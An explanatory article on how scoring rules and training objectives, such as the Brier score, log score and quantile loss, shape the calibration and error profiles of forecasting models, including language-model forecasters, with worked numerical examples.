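# How training objectives shape the errors of forecasting models

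## Probability forecasts and how their errors are measured

A forecasting model is a program that assigns probabilities to events whose outcome nobody knows yet, such as rain tomorrow or a central bank's next rate cut. To train it, developers run it on past cases, score its forecasts with a formula, and adjust it to improve the score. The formula is the *training objective*. It is called a *loss* if training minimises it and a *reward* if training maximises it. Developers usually judge the finished model by an average score as well, but two models with nearly the same average can make different kinds of errors, and the training objective can account for part of the difference.

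An overconfident forecaster and an underconfident one can get the same Brier score, a standard measure of forecast quality. Suppose both give storm probabilities for the same hundred days. The overconfident forecaster gives 90% on fifty of the days and 10% on the other fifty, while the underconfident one gives 70% and 30%. Storms arrive on 40 days in the first group and 10 in the second, so the right probabilities would have been 80% and 20%. Both forecasters get a Brier score of 0.17.

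The two forecasters are not equally useful to a harbour master deciding whether to close the port, and which one is better depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the rule for such decisions, which is to act when the probability exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of one false alarm and one miss. If a storm in an open harbour costs six times as much as a needless closure, the harbour should close when the probability is above one in seven, or about 14%. On the fifty days when the real risk is 20%, the bold forecaster's 10% keeps the harbour open, which costs 60 in units of one needless closure. The timid forecaster's 30% closes it, which costs 40. If the storm costs only three times as much as a needless closure, the threshold rises to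 25%. The forecasts still lead to the same decisions, but staying open now costs 30, while closing still costs 40.

Trained models can show this pattern too, though less clearly. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one language model to forecast news events, changing only the reward. On 965 held-out questions, the copy trained on the log score and the copy trained on the Brier score had nearly identical Brier scores, 0.1653 and 0.1648. The average gap between stated probability and observed frequency was 0.0434 for the log-score copy and 0.0568 for the Brier-score copy. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the comparison illustrates the pattern more than it proves it.

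### Scoring a forecast

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a probability forecast as an estimate of the probability that an event resolves to "yes", given only the information available before the decision time, with the resolution criterion and date fixed in advance. Turtel and colleagues, for example, asked whether the official March 2026 report would show that US consumer prices had risen by at least 4.0% over the year. The restriction on information matters a great deal for language models, because a model's score measures memory if the answer was already in its training text.

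Write p for the forecast and y for the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The *Brier score* is the squared difference:

(p − y)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and the worst possible score is 1. To use the score as a reward, developers flip its sign.

The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If the forecaster gave an event probability p, the score is ln p if the event occurs and ln(1 − p) if it does not. Higher is better, and the maximum is 0. A 70% forecast scores −0.36 if the event occurs and −1.20 if it does not. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, so Turtel and colleagues clipped every probability to the range from 0.001 to 0.999, which makes the worst possible score about −6.9. The negative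 of the log score, called *log loss* or *cross-entropy*, is a very common loss in machine learning.

Both scores share a property that makes them usable at all. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability that she really holds, and *strictly proper* if no other report does as well. They trace the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea at least to Good in 1952. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the true probability is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is

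p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when q = p. The two storm forecasters tie because the bold one is ten points above the true 80% and the timid one is ten points below, and squaring removes the sign of the error. The log score favors the timid forecaster, who averages −0.526 against the bold forecaster's −0.545, because it penalizes the bold forecaster more heavily when the less likely outcome occurs.

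A proper scoring rule gives the honest forecast the best expected score, but a different forecast can score better on any single event. If the true chance is 80%, a report of 90% beats the honest report whenever the event happens, which is four times in five, but it loses on average. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) describes a simulation of 250 worlds in which an overconfident forecast got a higher log score than the perfectly calibrated one 60% of the time, although the calibrated forecast was ahead by 1.16 nats on average (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm). A handful of outcomes is too few to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one, and a training procedure that uses one outcome per question has the same problem.

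### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is *calibrated* if stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. The idea comes from meteorology. Silva Filho and colleagues quote an old explanation from the UK Met Office that an 80% chance of rain means rain will fall where the reader is on about 80% of days with such a forecast. One dry day does not make the forecast wrong, and assessing calibration requires a long run of days.

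Calibration is usually shown with a *reliability diagram*. An analyst sorts the forecasts into bins, say 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on, and plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average forecast. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. Silva Filho and colleagues draw one from 123 rain forecasts that Hallenbeck published in 1920. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts (53%) in the 40–49% bin. Most of the other bins also lie a little above the diagonal, meaning that it rained more often than the forecasts implied. The two highest bins hold one forecast each, and both came true, so the 100% frequency plotted there is almost no evidence of how well calibrated such forecasts are.

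*Overconfidence* means probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the observed frequencies, and *underconfidence* means the reverse. In the storm example, the bold forecaster's points fall below the diagonal at the top of the scale (90% stated, 80% observed) and above it at the bottom. The timid forecaster's points do the opposite. Neither term applies when every probability is too high or every one is too low. A model's *error profile* consists of the direction of its errors, their place on the probability scale and the noise in them.

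A forecaster who knows only that storms come on half of all days, and gives 50% every day, is perfectly calibrated but no use to a harbour. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025) point out more generally, in *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, that a model which returns the overall frequency for every input is calibrated even though its accuracy is at chance level. Such a model lacks *discrimination*, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The common measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not, with ties counting half. The constant forecaster gets 0.5. The bold and the timid forecaster both get 0.8, because AUC depends only on how the forecasts rank the days, and they rank them in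 the same order.

Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal of forecasting roughly as making forecasts as *sharp*, or concentrated, as possible, subject to calibration.

### Expected calibration error and its blind spots

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) boils the reliability diagram down to one number. For each bin, take the absolute gap between average forecast and observed frequency, weight it by the bin's share of all forecasts, and add up:

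ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |observed frequency in b − average forecast in b|

Here n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b, and N is the total number of forecasts. Turtel and colleagues use ten bins. A score of zero is ideal. Both storm forecasters score 0.10, so this measure does not distinguish the bold forecaster from the timid one either.

A more serious problem is that the ECE depends on the choice of bins, and Moskvichev and Sejdinovic call it highly sensitive to that choice. If a model makes a hundred forecasts of 2% and a hundred of 8%, and five events occur in each group, every forecast is off by three percentage points. But both groups fall into the bin from 0 to 10%, where the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 5%, so the ECE is zero. Narrower bins would reveal the error, but each would hold fewer forecasts, and chance alone would then create gaps between the average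 forecast and the observed frequency. The ECE uses the absolute values of these gaps, so they cannot cancel, and a perfectly calibrated model with few forecasts per bin gets a positive ECE.

Because ECE weights errors by the number of forecasts they affect, it can be low even when a model's rare forecasts are badly wrong. Suppose a model makes 980 forecasts of 5%, of which 49 come true, and 20 forecasts of 95%, of which only 10 come true. The large group is perfectly calibrated, and the small group is severely overconfident. Yet the ECE is 0.45 × 20/1000, or 0.009, far below that of either trained model above. If those 20 forecasts are the ones that trigger an evacuation, the low ECE is dangerously misleading. The weighting also means that if one model often makes forecasts near 0% or 100% and another seldom does, their ECEs reflect errors in different parts of the probability scale. Partly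 for this reason, Moskvichev and Sejdinovic consider ECE poorly suited to ranking models, which is its most common use.

### Murphy's decomposition

Calibration and discrimination look like separate virtues, but the Brier score contains both. The standard way to take it apart, which Turtel and colleagues credit to a 1973 paper by Murphy, groups together all forecasts with the same stated probability:

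Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Reliability* is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group, so a lower value is better, despite the name. *Resolution* is the average squared distance between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency. It is large when the forecaster has sorted the events into groups whose observed frequencies differ widely. *Uncertainty* is the overall frequency times one minus that frequency, so it depends only on the events.

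The bold storm forecaster made 50 forecasts of 0.9, of which 40 came true, and 50 forecasts of 0.1, of which 10 came true. The gap between forecast and observed frequency is 0.1 in both groups, so reliability is 0.1² = 0.01. The observed frequencies, 0.8 and 0.2, each lie 0.3 from the overall frequency of 0.5, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The Brier score is therefore 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17. Averaging the daily squared errors gives the same result, (80 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.17.

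Two more forecasters on the same hundred days help show what the terms measure. The first is calibrated but knows a little less about storms. Her fifty forecasts of 78% come true 39 times, and her fifty forecasts of 22% come true 11 times. The second always forecasts 50%.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | ECE | AUC | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold (90% / 10%) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.545 |
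| Timid (70% / 30%) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.526 |
| Calibrated, less informed (78% / 22%) | 0 | 0.078 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.78 | −0.527 |
| Constant (50%) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.693 |

Three of the four forecasters have the same Brier score to two decimals, but they need different remedies. Anyone who notices the bold forecaster's habit can read her 90% as 80% and her 10% as 20%, which lowers her score to 0.16. *Recalibration*, a correction fitted after training, does the same for a model. It cannot help the calibrated forecaster, who needs better information. The decomposition does not distinguish bold forecasters from timid ones, because reliability squares the gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Telling them apart requires the diagram or a score that treats the two directions of error differently.

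The uncertainty term also makes Brier scores hard to compare across different sets of questions. In a desert where it rains on 2% of days, a constant forecast of 2% has a Brier score of about 0.02, which looks excellent but reflects no skill. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same situations. Of the 965 questions that Turtel and colleagues used, 28.5% resolved to "yes", so a constant forecast of 28.5% would have scored 0.204. The score of 0.165 is a real but moderate improvement on that. Turtel and colleagues also use a newer, model-based split of the Brier score into bias, information and noise.

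### Which forecasters learn this way

Much of the evidence on training objectives concerns neural classifiers, networks that assign a probability to each possible label for an image, email or scan. Their usual fault is overconfidence. Studies often check only the probability of the most likely label, and Silva Filho and colleagues point out that this is a much weaker test than checking the probabilities of all the labels.

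Language models that forecast world events are newer. They read news and data, reason in text and end with a probability or a distribution. Thinking Machines Lab describes an agent, built by the forecasting company Mantic, that does its own research with tools that return only information from before the forecast date. Weather models, by contrast, mostly forecast quantities, such as temperature or wind speed. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) can measure the error of these forecasts, as the Brier score does for forecasts of events.

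Language-model forecasters have become good enough that people will act on their probabilities. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a margin indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the margin was 20.03 points. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot. These average scores don't show whether the bots err on the same questions as the professionals, or in the same direction.

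## The forecast that each objective asks for

A training objective *asks for* the forecast that gives it the best expected value, given the information available to the model. A model with unlimited data and an optimiser that always finds the best solution would report exactly that forecast. It may not be the forecast users want, and in that case more data and better optimisation only bring the model closer to the wrong one.

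### Forecasts of a quantity

Suppose tomorrow has a 90% chance of no rain and a 10% chance of 50 mm. If a model has these probabilities exactly right but must output a single figure x, the loss determines which figure it outputs.

In this example, tomorrow has a 90% chance of staying dry and a 10% chance of 50 mm of rain, and the model forecasts x mm. With squared error, the expected loss is 0.9x² + 0.1(x − 50)², which is lowest at the mean, 5 mm, even though that amount cannot occur. With absolute error, the expected loss for any forecast between 0 and 50 mm is 0.9x + 0.1(50 − x), or 5 + 0.8x. The best forecast is then the median, 0 mm, because each extra millimetre increases the error in the 90% of cases that stay dry and reduces it in the other 10%.

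*Quantile loss*, also called pinball loss, puts different prices on the two directions of error. For the 95% quantile, each millimetre of over-forecasting costs 0.05 and each millimetre of under-forecasting costs 0.95. Raising the forecast pays as long as the chance of a larger value is above 5%. The chance of more than 0 mm is 10%, so the best forecast is 50 mm. The expected losses are:

| Forecast | Squared error | Absolute error | Quantile loss (95%) |
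|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 250 | **5** | 4.75 |
| 5 mm | **225** | 9 | 4.50 |
| 50 mm | 2,250 | 45 | **2.25** |

If the developer had chosen the 90% quantile, every forecast from 0 to 50 mm would have had the same expected loss, so the objective would not have determined a single best forecast.

Different users need different numbers. A reservoir manager who adds up a hundred such days needs the mean, because 100 × 5 mm gives the expected total of 500 mm, while the medians add up to zero. An engineer sizing a storm drain needs the high quantile. Problems arise when users mistake one summary for another. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2024), in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*, explain that the same results hold for machine-learning models, so an algorithm that minimises absolute error predicts the median. They add that a model can approximate the whole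 distribution by predicting many closely spaced quantiles.

A mismatch between the forecast and the error measure can make an uninformed forecaster look better than an informed one. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) demonstrates this with 100,000 simulated daily forecasts of a volatile asset value. A "statistician" knows the process that generates the data and reports the true mean each day, while a "pessimist" reports 0.05 every day. The statistician has a much lower squared error (5.07 versus 7.61), but the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 versus 0.97). Most of the values are small and a few are very large, so the median, which minimizes expected absolute error, is less than half the mean. A forecaster with the statistician's knowledge who reports the median gets an absolute error of 0.86, lower than either of the others.

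Percentage error is even worse because it divides each miss by the actual value, so days with values near zero dominate the average. In this simulation, the forecast with the lowest percentage error is the smallest positive number the rules allow. Yet Gneiting cites a 1995 survey in which 52% of business respondents used percentage error and 10% used squared error. A sales model trained to minimize percentage error is likely to forecast too low.

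For some summaries, no loss that scores a single reported number against the outcome makes the summary's true value the best report in general. Gneiting proves this for conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure of financial risk that averages the outcomes in, say, the worst 5% of cases.

### Rewards for probabilities

A yes-or-no event can be treated as a quantity that equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The mean of that quantity is the event's probability, so forecasting the true probability minimizes expected squared error (the Brier score). The median is 1 if the event is more likely than not and 0 if it is less likely, so expected absolute error is lowest when the model forecasts 1 or 0, even if the outcome is uncertain.

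Take the reward 1 − |q − y|, where q is the report and y the outcome, and suppose the true probability is 0.7. The reward is q if the event happens and 1 − q if it doesn't, so the expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

Suppose a forecaster believes that a yes-or-no event has a probability of 0.7, and its reward is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Its expected reward is 0.58 if it reports 0.7, but 0.70 if it reports 1. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) traces the problem to linearity. The expected reward changes linearly with the report, so it is always highest at 0 or 1. The log score is the logarithm of the same reward, and taking the logarithm makes the rule strictly proper, meaning that only an honest report maximizes the expected score. The linear formula also applies to a language model that receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.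 *SanSi* (2026) points out that the model's expected reward is highest when it puts all its probability on one option.

Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, has a different defect, which is that it ignores how far a forecast is from 50%. If the true probability is 0.7, forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 are both correct 70% of the time, so they get the same score on average. *Properization* (2018) defends accuracy against bloggers who call it improper. Strictly speaking, the defence is right, because no forecast scores better on average than the honest one, but many score equally well. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes the same limitation for any other threshold. A score based on the harbour master's 14% threshold would measure exactly the decision he has to make, but it would treat 15% and 99% as equally good forecasts, so a colleague with a 25% threshold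 could not rely on a model trained that way.

Outcome-dependent weights move the best report as well, sometimes by a startling amount. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found such weights in the scoring rule of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The rule averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the life of a question, but a question could end early if the event happened. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening after two weeks. Otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves to "no". If the event happens, the first two weeks are the question's whole life and the early forecast q counts in full. If it doesn't, they are 2 weeks out of 52. The expected score is

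0.1(1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q²

plus a term for the later forecasts. Lower is better, and the minimum is at q = 74%, for an event with a 10% chance. Developers who deliberately give rare events extra weight in training shift the best report in the same way, and focal loss, a variant of log loss that plays down easy cases, also asks for something other than the true probability.

Even under a strictly proper rule, the best forecast is the probability of the *recorded* outcome. If the records are wrong 5% of the time in both directions, an event with a true probability of 1% is recorded as a "yes" about 5.9% of the time, so the best forecast is 5.9%. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a related case in which true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With 5% of records wrong, a forecaster who never goes below 9% or above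 91% gets a better expected log score than one who reports the true probabilities. The paper cites error rates of 1 to 5% for questions that an AI search tool resolved, so the effect can arise in practice, and it could matter a lot to users who care about very small risks.

### Prizes for the best forecaster

A contest can use a strictly proper score and still discourage honest forecasts, because contestants want the highest rank rather than the highest expected score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a minimal example. One forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and her rival reports 90%. If she reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. Reporting 95% instead raises her estimated chance of winning to 80%, because she then wins whenever the event happens.

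The winner of a 2017 Kaggle contest on college basketball acted on this incentive. He modelled the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a deterministic rule can make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy. They propose picking the winner by a lottery in which a better score brings a better chance of winning.

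Adding questions to a tournament reduces the gain from distorting a forecast, provided the questions are independent. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect forecaster against 30 others in a five-question tournament. She finished in the top three 13.46% of the time with honest forecasts, 16.2% when she distorted one forecast, and 17.3% when she distorted two. With 5,000 simulated tournaments per setting, the difference between distorting one and two could be chance. In tournaments with more than about ten questions, distorting one forecast helped much less.

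The outcomes of real forecasting questions are often strongly correlated. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 facing hundreds of questions about American politics and economics in 2025, many of which depend on who wins the presidential election. An honest forecaster would answer each question under both election results and average the two answers, weighted by the probability of each result. A forecaster who wants to rank first should instead assume one candidate will win and answer every question on that assumption. She will score terribly if that candidate loses, but if the candidate wins, no honest forecaster can match her score.

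The argument can be reduced to a toy model in which a hidden fair coin decides whether each flip in a series of N has a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of landing heads. Two bold forecasters always predict heads with probability 2/3 and 1/3 respectively, while a calibrated forecaster always gives 1/2. The calibrated forecaster's expected log score is −0.69N in either case. The bold forecaster who guessed the hidden coin correctly expects −0.64N, and the other expects −0.87N. Averaged over both cases, the calibrated forecaster does best, with −0.69N against about −0.75N for each bold forecaster. With enough flips, though, she almost never finishes first. Adding flips makes her more certain to lose to the bold forecaster who guessed correctly, because all the flips depend on the same hidden coin.

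This matters even if language models have no intention to win, because a developer who tests many models and keeps the one with the top score favours models whose biases happened to match that year's events. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models make such consistent bets, since their answers often don't agree with one another. They suggest testing over several separate periods with different starting dates, so that one election can't determine the result of every comparison.

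### Trading profit

In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay 1 if an event happens, and the price serves as the market's probability. Suppose the price is 0.50 and the true probability is 0.60. Every "yes" share then has an expected profit of 0.10, whatever its buyer believes. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) use these numbers in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* to show that a forecaster who gives the event a 90% chance makes money on average, even though her squared distance from the true probability is nine times the market's.

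If every bet is one share, expected profit depends only on which side of the price the forecast falls, so this is again a measure of accuracy, with the price as the threshold. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used hypothetical one-share bets to evaluate language models, and the best model earned $54 on $428 of bets. This is decent evidence that the model often picked the right side of the price, but it hardly tests whether its 90% forecasts should have been 60%.

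Bold forecasts earn a higher expected profit when the stake grows with the gap between forecast and price. Suppose the price is 50% and the forecaster buys a fraction of a share equal to the gap. An honest forecast of 60% buys 0.1 shares, for an expected profit of 0.01. A forecast of 90% buys 0.4 shares and raises the expected profit to 0.04, and a forecast of 100% raises it to 0.05. Expected profit is linear in the forecast, as in the absolute-error case, so it keeps rising until the stake reaches its cap. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reaches the corresponding result for a risk-neutral bettor with a fixed budget, who should put the whole budget on one side.

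The same analysis applies to a bettor who maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth. She should divide her budget between "yes" and "no" in proportion to her true probabilities, just as a forecaster judged by the log score should report hers. If she puts a fraction q of a budget of 1 on "yes" at price m and the event happens, her log wealth is ln q − ln m, which is her log score minus the market's.

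Gu and colleagues also prove that betting in proportion to the gap between forecast and price has a positive expected profit whenever the forecaster's expected Brier score beats the market's, as long as her trades barely move the price. But the most accurate forecast may not be the most profitable, because expected profit also includes a term that grows with that gap. An automated market maker raises the price as a trader buys, and the added cost exactly cancels this term, leaving only the gain in accuracy. Kalshi and Polymarket, the largest exchanges, instead match orders between traders, which does not ensure this cancellation.

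Paleka and colleagues recommend live trading as a final test of forecasting systems. *Foresight Arena* (2026) raises doubts about this test because profit depends on timing, bet size and the choice of markets as well as forecasting skill. It cites an experiment in which six leading models lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi but only 1.1% on Polymarket. Profit may still be evidence that a model's forecasts contain information missing from market prices. When profit is the training reward, the best strategy is to place the largest allowed bet on the underpriced side.

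### Which distortions a correction can undo

Recalibration can reverse some of these distortions. If known weights turned a 10% chance into a report of 74%, an analyst can convert the 74% back to 10%. Recalibration cannot undo the effect of absolute error, because a perfect learner reports 1 for every event with a probability between 51% and 99% and its output no longer distinguishes them. A bet on one election winner is hard to detect before the election, because the forecaster's earlier record may look excellent.

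Strictly proper rewards avoid these problems when the recorded outcomes are correct and training maximises the average score. Turtel and colleagues trained models with five such rewards. The same forecast maximises the expected score under all five, but the models still made different errors.

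## Why proper scoring rules leave different errors

All strictly proper scoring rules have the same best forecast, but they differ in how heavily they penalize other forecasts. This difference matters because training doesn't always find the best forecast. A model must handle very different cases with one set of parameters, it learns from limited data, and its developers stop training at some point. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic suspect that statistical tests of calibration may end up rejecting every sufficiently sophisticated model. Some error remains, and training tends towards the errors that the chosen rule penalizes least.

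### The price of an error

The *miscalibration penalty* is the expected score that a forecaster loses by reporting q when the true probability is p. Under the Brier score it is (q − p)². Under the log score it is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The two expressions look unrelated, but both are cases of one formula:

penalty = ∫ |p − c| w(c) dc, taken over all c between q and p

The function w is the rule's *weight function*. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) derive the formula in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*. As the report q moves away from p, the expected loss rises at the rate |q − p| · w(q), and adding up these increases from p to q gives the penalty. Any weight function that is positive across the whole scale yields a strictly proper rule, so there are infinitely many strictly proper rules.

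For the Brier score, w is constant at 2, although Buja and colleagues drop the factor and write 1. For the log score, w is 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1. A third common rule, the *spherical score*, divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(q² + (1 − q)²). Its weight function is (c² + (1 − c)²)^(−3/2), which peaks at 50%.

Suppose an event has a true rate of 1%. One model predicts 0.1%, ten times too low, and another predicts 5%, five times too high.

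| Rule | Weight at 1% | Weight at 50% | Penalty for reporting 0.1% | Penalty for reporting 5% | Ratio of penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 0.000081 | 0.0016 | 20 |
| Log | 101 | 4 | 0.0141 | 0.0247 | 1.8 |
| Spherical | 1.03 | 2.83 | 0.000041 | 0.00089 | 22 |

Penalties can be compared only within a row, because multiplying a score by a positive constant changes neither its best forecast nor its rankings. When the true probability is 1%, the Brier score makes a report of 5% about 20 times as bad as a report of 0.1%, because it squares the errors, which are 4 and 0.9 percentage points. The log score makes it only 1.8 times as bad. A report of 0.1% is as bad as a report of 1.9% under the Brier score, but as bad as a report of about 3.7% under the log score. If a model must err on a rare event, training on the log score therefore penalizes understating the probability much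 more heavily, relative to overstating it, than training on the Brier score does.

For small errors, the penalty is roughly ½w(p)(q − p)². The log score therefore penalizes a small error at 1% about 25 times as much as an equal error at 50%. The Brier score penalizes the two equally, and the spherical score penalizes the error at 1% a little over a third as much as the one at 50%.

### A weight for every user

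The weight function also has a practical meaning, which goes back to *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989). If someone acts whenever the forecast exceeds a threshold c, we can scale their losses so that a false alarm has loss c and a miss has loss 1 − c. When the true probability is p, the expected loss is c(1 − p) from acting and (1 − c)p from not acting. The difference is c − p, so a forecast that leads to the wrong decision adds |p − c| to the expected loss, while a forecast on the correct side of the threshold adds nothing, however inaccurate it is.

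The integral adds up these losses for everyone whose threshold lies between the forecast and the true risk, and w(c) is the number of people with threshold c. If the true risk is 20% and the bold forecaster says 10%, the harbour master's threshold of one in seven lies between them, and his loss is 0.2 − 0.143, or 0.057, on this scale.

Schervish proved that his method of comparing forecasters includes every proper scoring rule and every simple problem with two possible decisions. The philosopher Levinstein uses this theorem to show that, under some natural assumptions, averaging the practical losses from all the decisions someone might base on a probability gives a proper scoring rule.

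Choosing a rule therefore amounts to assuming how users' thresholds are distributed. The Brier score corresponds to thresholds spread evenly over the probability scale, so users with thresholds between 40% and 60% have 22 times the total weight of users with thresholds between 0.1% and 1%. The log score corresponds to thresholds spread evenly over the log odds, which gives the users between 0.1% and 1% almost three times the total weight of those between 40% and 60%. The log score's distribution fits evacuation planners and insurers better than the Brier score's does. A person who only wants to know which of two outcomes is more likely has a threshold of 50%, and the spherical score gives that threshold more weight than any other threshold.

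### When the rules begin to disagree

A model that can give only one probability for all cases ends up with the same forecast under every strictly proper rule. If 10 of 1,000 training cases ended in a flood, the average loss changes at the rate w(q)(q − 0.01) as the forecast q rises. This rate is zero only at q = 1%, whatever the weight function w. If no cases ended in a flood, every rule leads to a forecast of 0%. This includes the log score, even though the expected log loss of that forecast would be infinite if floods were possible.

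By the same argument, a model that can set a separate probability for each group of cases learns the same probabilities under every rule. The results differ only when one parameter affects several forecasts, so that improving one makes another worse.

Here is about the simplest model of that kind. It deals with two equally large groups of cases, in which the event happens at rates of 2% and 40%. The model can recognise the groups, but it can only output q for the first and 5q for the second. The true rates differ by a factor of 20, so no q is right for both. Setting the rate of change of the total loss to zero gives

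w(q)(q − 0.02) + 5w(5q)(5q − 0.40) = 0

With the Brier score's constant weights, this reduces to 26q = 2.02, so q is about 0.078. With the log score's weights, it becomes 10q² − 6.5q + 0.42 = 0, and q is about 0.073. Solving the spherical version numerically gives a q of 0.079.

| Training objective | Forecast where the true rate is 2% | Forecast where the true rate is 40% | Brier score | Log score |
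|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 7.8% | 38.8% | 0.1315 | −0.4018 |
| Log | 7.3% | 36.4% | 0.1318 | −0.4011 |
| Spherical | 7.9% | 39.4% | 0.1315 | −0.4022 |

All three models overstate the probability of the rare event and understate that of the common one. The log-trained model has the smallest error on the rare event and the largest on the common one, because at its solution the weight function is 14.8 for the rare group and 4.3 for the common group. The models' Brier scores differ by 0.0003. The models trained on the Brier and log scores necessarily each score best under their own rule here, because each is the best available model under that rule.

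Which model is more useful depends on the user's threshold for acting. At 7.5%, the Brier-trained model triggers needless alarms for the whole 2% group, and the log-trained model doesn't. At 37.5%, the log-trained model leads to the wrong decision because it forecasts 36.4% for cases that warrant action.

A user with a threshold of 5% gets needless alarms from all three. The restricted model could avoid them with q = 3%. It would then forecast 3% and 15%, which lie on the correct sides of 5%, but its Brier score would be much worse, at 0.161. Buja and colleagues conclude from cases like this that a model too simple to get all the probabilities right may still get every decision at one threshold right, but it usually needs different parameters for different thresholds. They recommend "tailoring", or choosing a weight function that peaks near the threshold that matters, and define a beta family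 of rules for doing so. They also warn that the log score's heavy weights near 0 and 1 can make a biased model perform badly at both ends.

In the same paper, Buja and colleagues expect tailoring to help most with simple models, such as linear ones, and much less with flexible models that can fit each region of the data separately. Large language models are very flexible, so the two-group example shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how much the choice of rule changes them. The example does show that a difference of a few percentage points in the forecasts can barely change the average score.

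### Weights in the training step

The weight function also affects how fast a model corrects an error, even if it could eventually correct all of them. Many classifiers compute an unrestricted number z and convert it into a probability with the logistic function, q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training adjusts z in proportion to the slope of the loss. From the general formula in Buja and colleagues, the expected slope is

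(q − p) · w(q) · q(1 − q)

Under the log score, w(q) and q(1 − q) cancel, so the slope is q − p, the error. Under the Brier score, the slope is 2(q − p)q(1 − q), which is close to zero when the forecast is near 0 or 1.

For the event with a true rate of 1%, a classifier that forecasts 5% has a slope of 0.04 under the log score and 0.0038 under the Brier score. One that forecasts 0.1% has slopes of −0.009 and −0.000018. The correction to the high forecast is therefore about four times as strong as the correction to the low one under the log score, and about 210 times as strong under the Brier score. If developers stop training early, a Brier-trained classifier that has drifted to 0.1% will probably still forecast about 0.1%. This calculation covers classifiers with a logistic output and doesn't apply directly to a language model that writes its probability as text and learns from a reward.

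### Misspecified forecasts

Statisticians call a model *misspecified* if no setting of its parameters gives the right forecasts, as is the case for the two-group model. Models that forecast quantities can also be misspecified. In *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, Patton (2019) worked out the consequences for fitting and ranking such models.

In his fitting example, a quantity depends on the square of a predictor, plus noise, but the forecaster wrongly fits a straight line. He fits the line with different loss functions from a family in which forecasting the mean always minimizes the expected loss. A correct model would come out the same under all of them, but the straight line changes with the loss function. If the predictor has a mean and variance of 1, squared error gives a slope of 2, a loss that puts more weight on errors at low forecasts gives a slope of 1, and one that puts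 more weight on errors at high forecasts gives a slope of 4. Only the loss function differs between the three fits, and each line fits best where its loss function has the most weight.

The choice of proper scoring rule can also change how forecasters rank. Patton proves that all proper scoring rules rank two forecasters the same way if both use correctly specified models, neither model contains estimation error, and one forecaster knows everything the other knows. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the rule, and Patton argues that it usually does in realistic settings.

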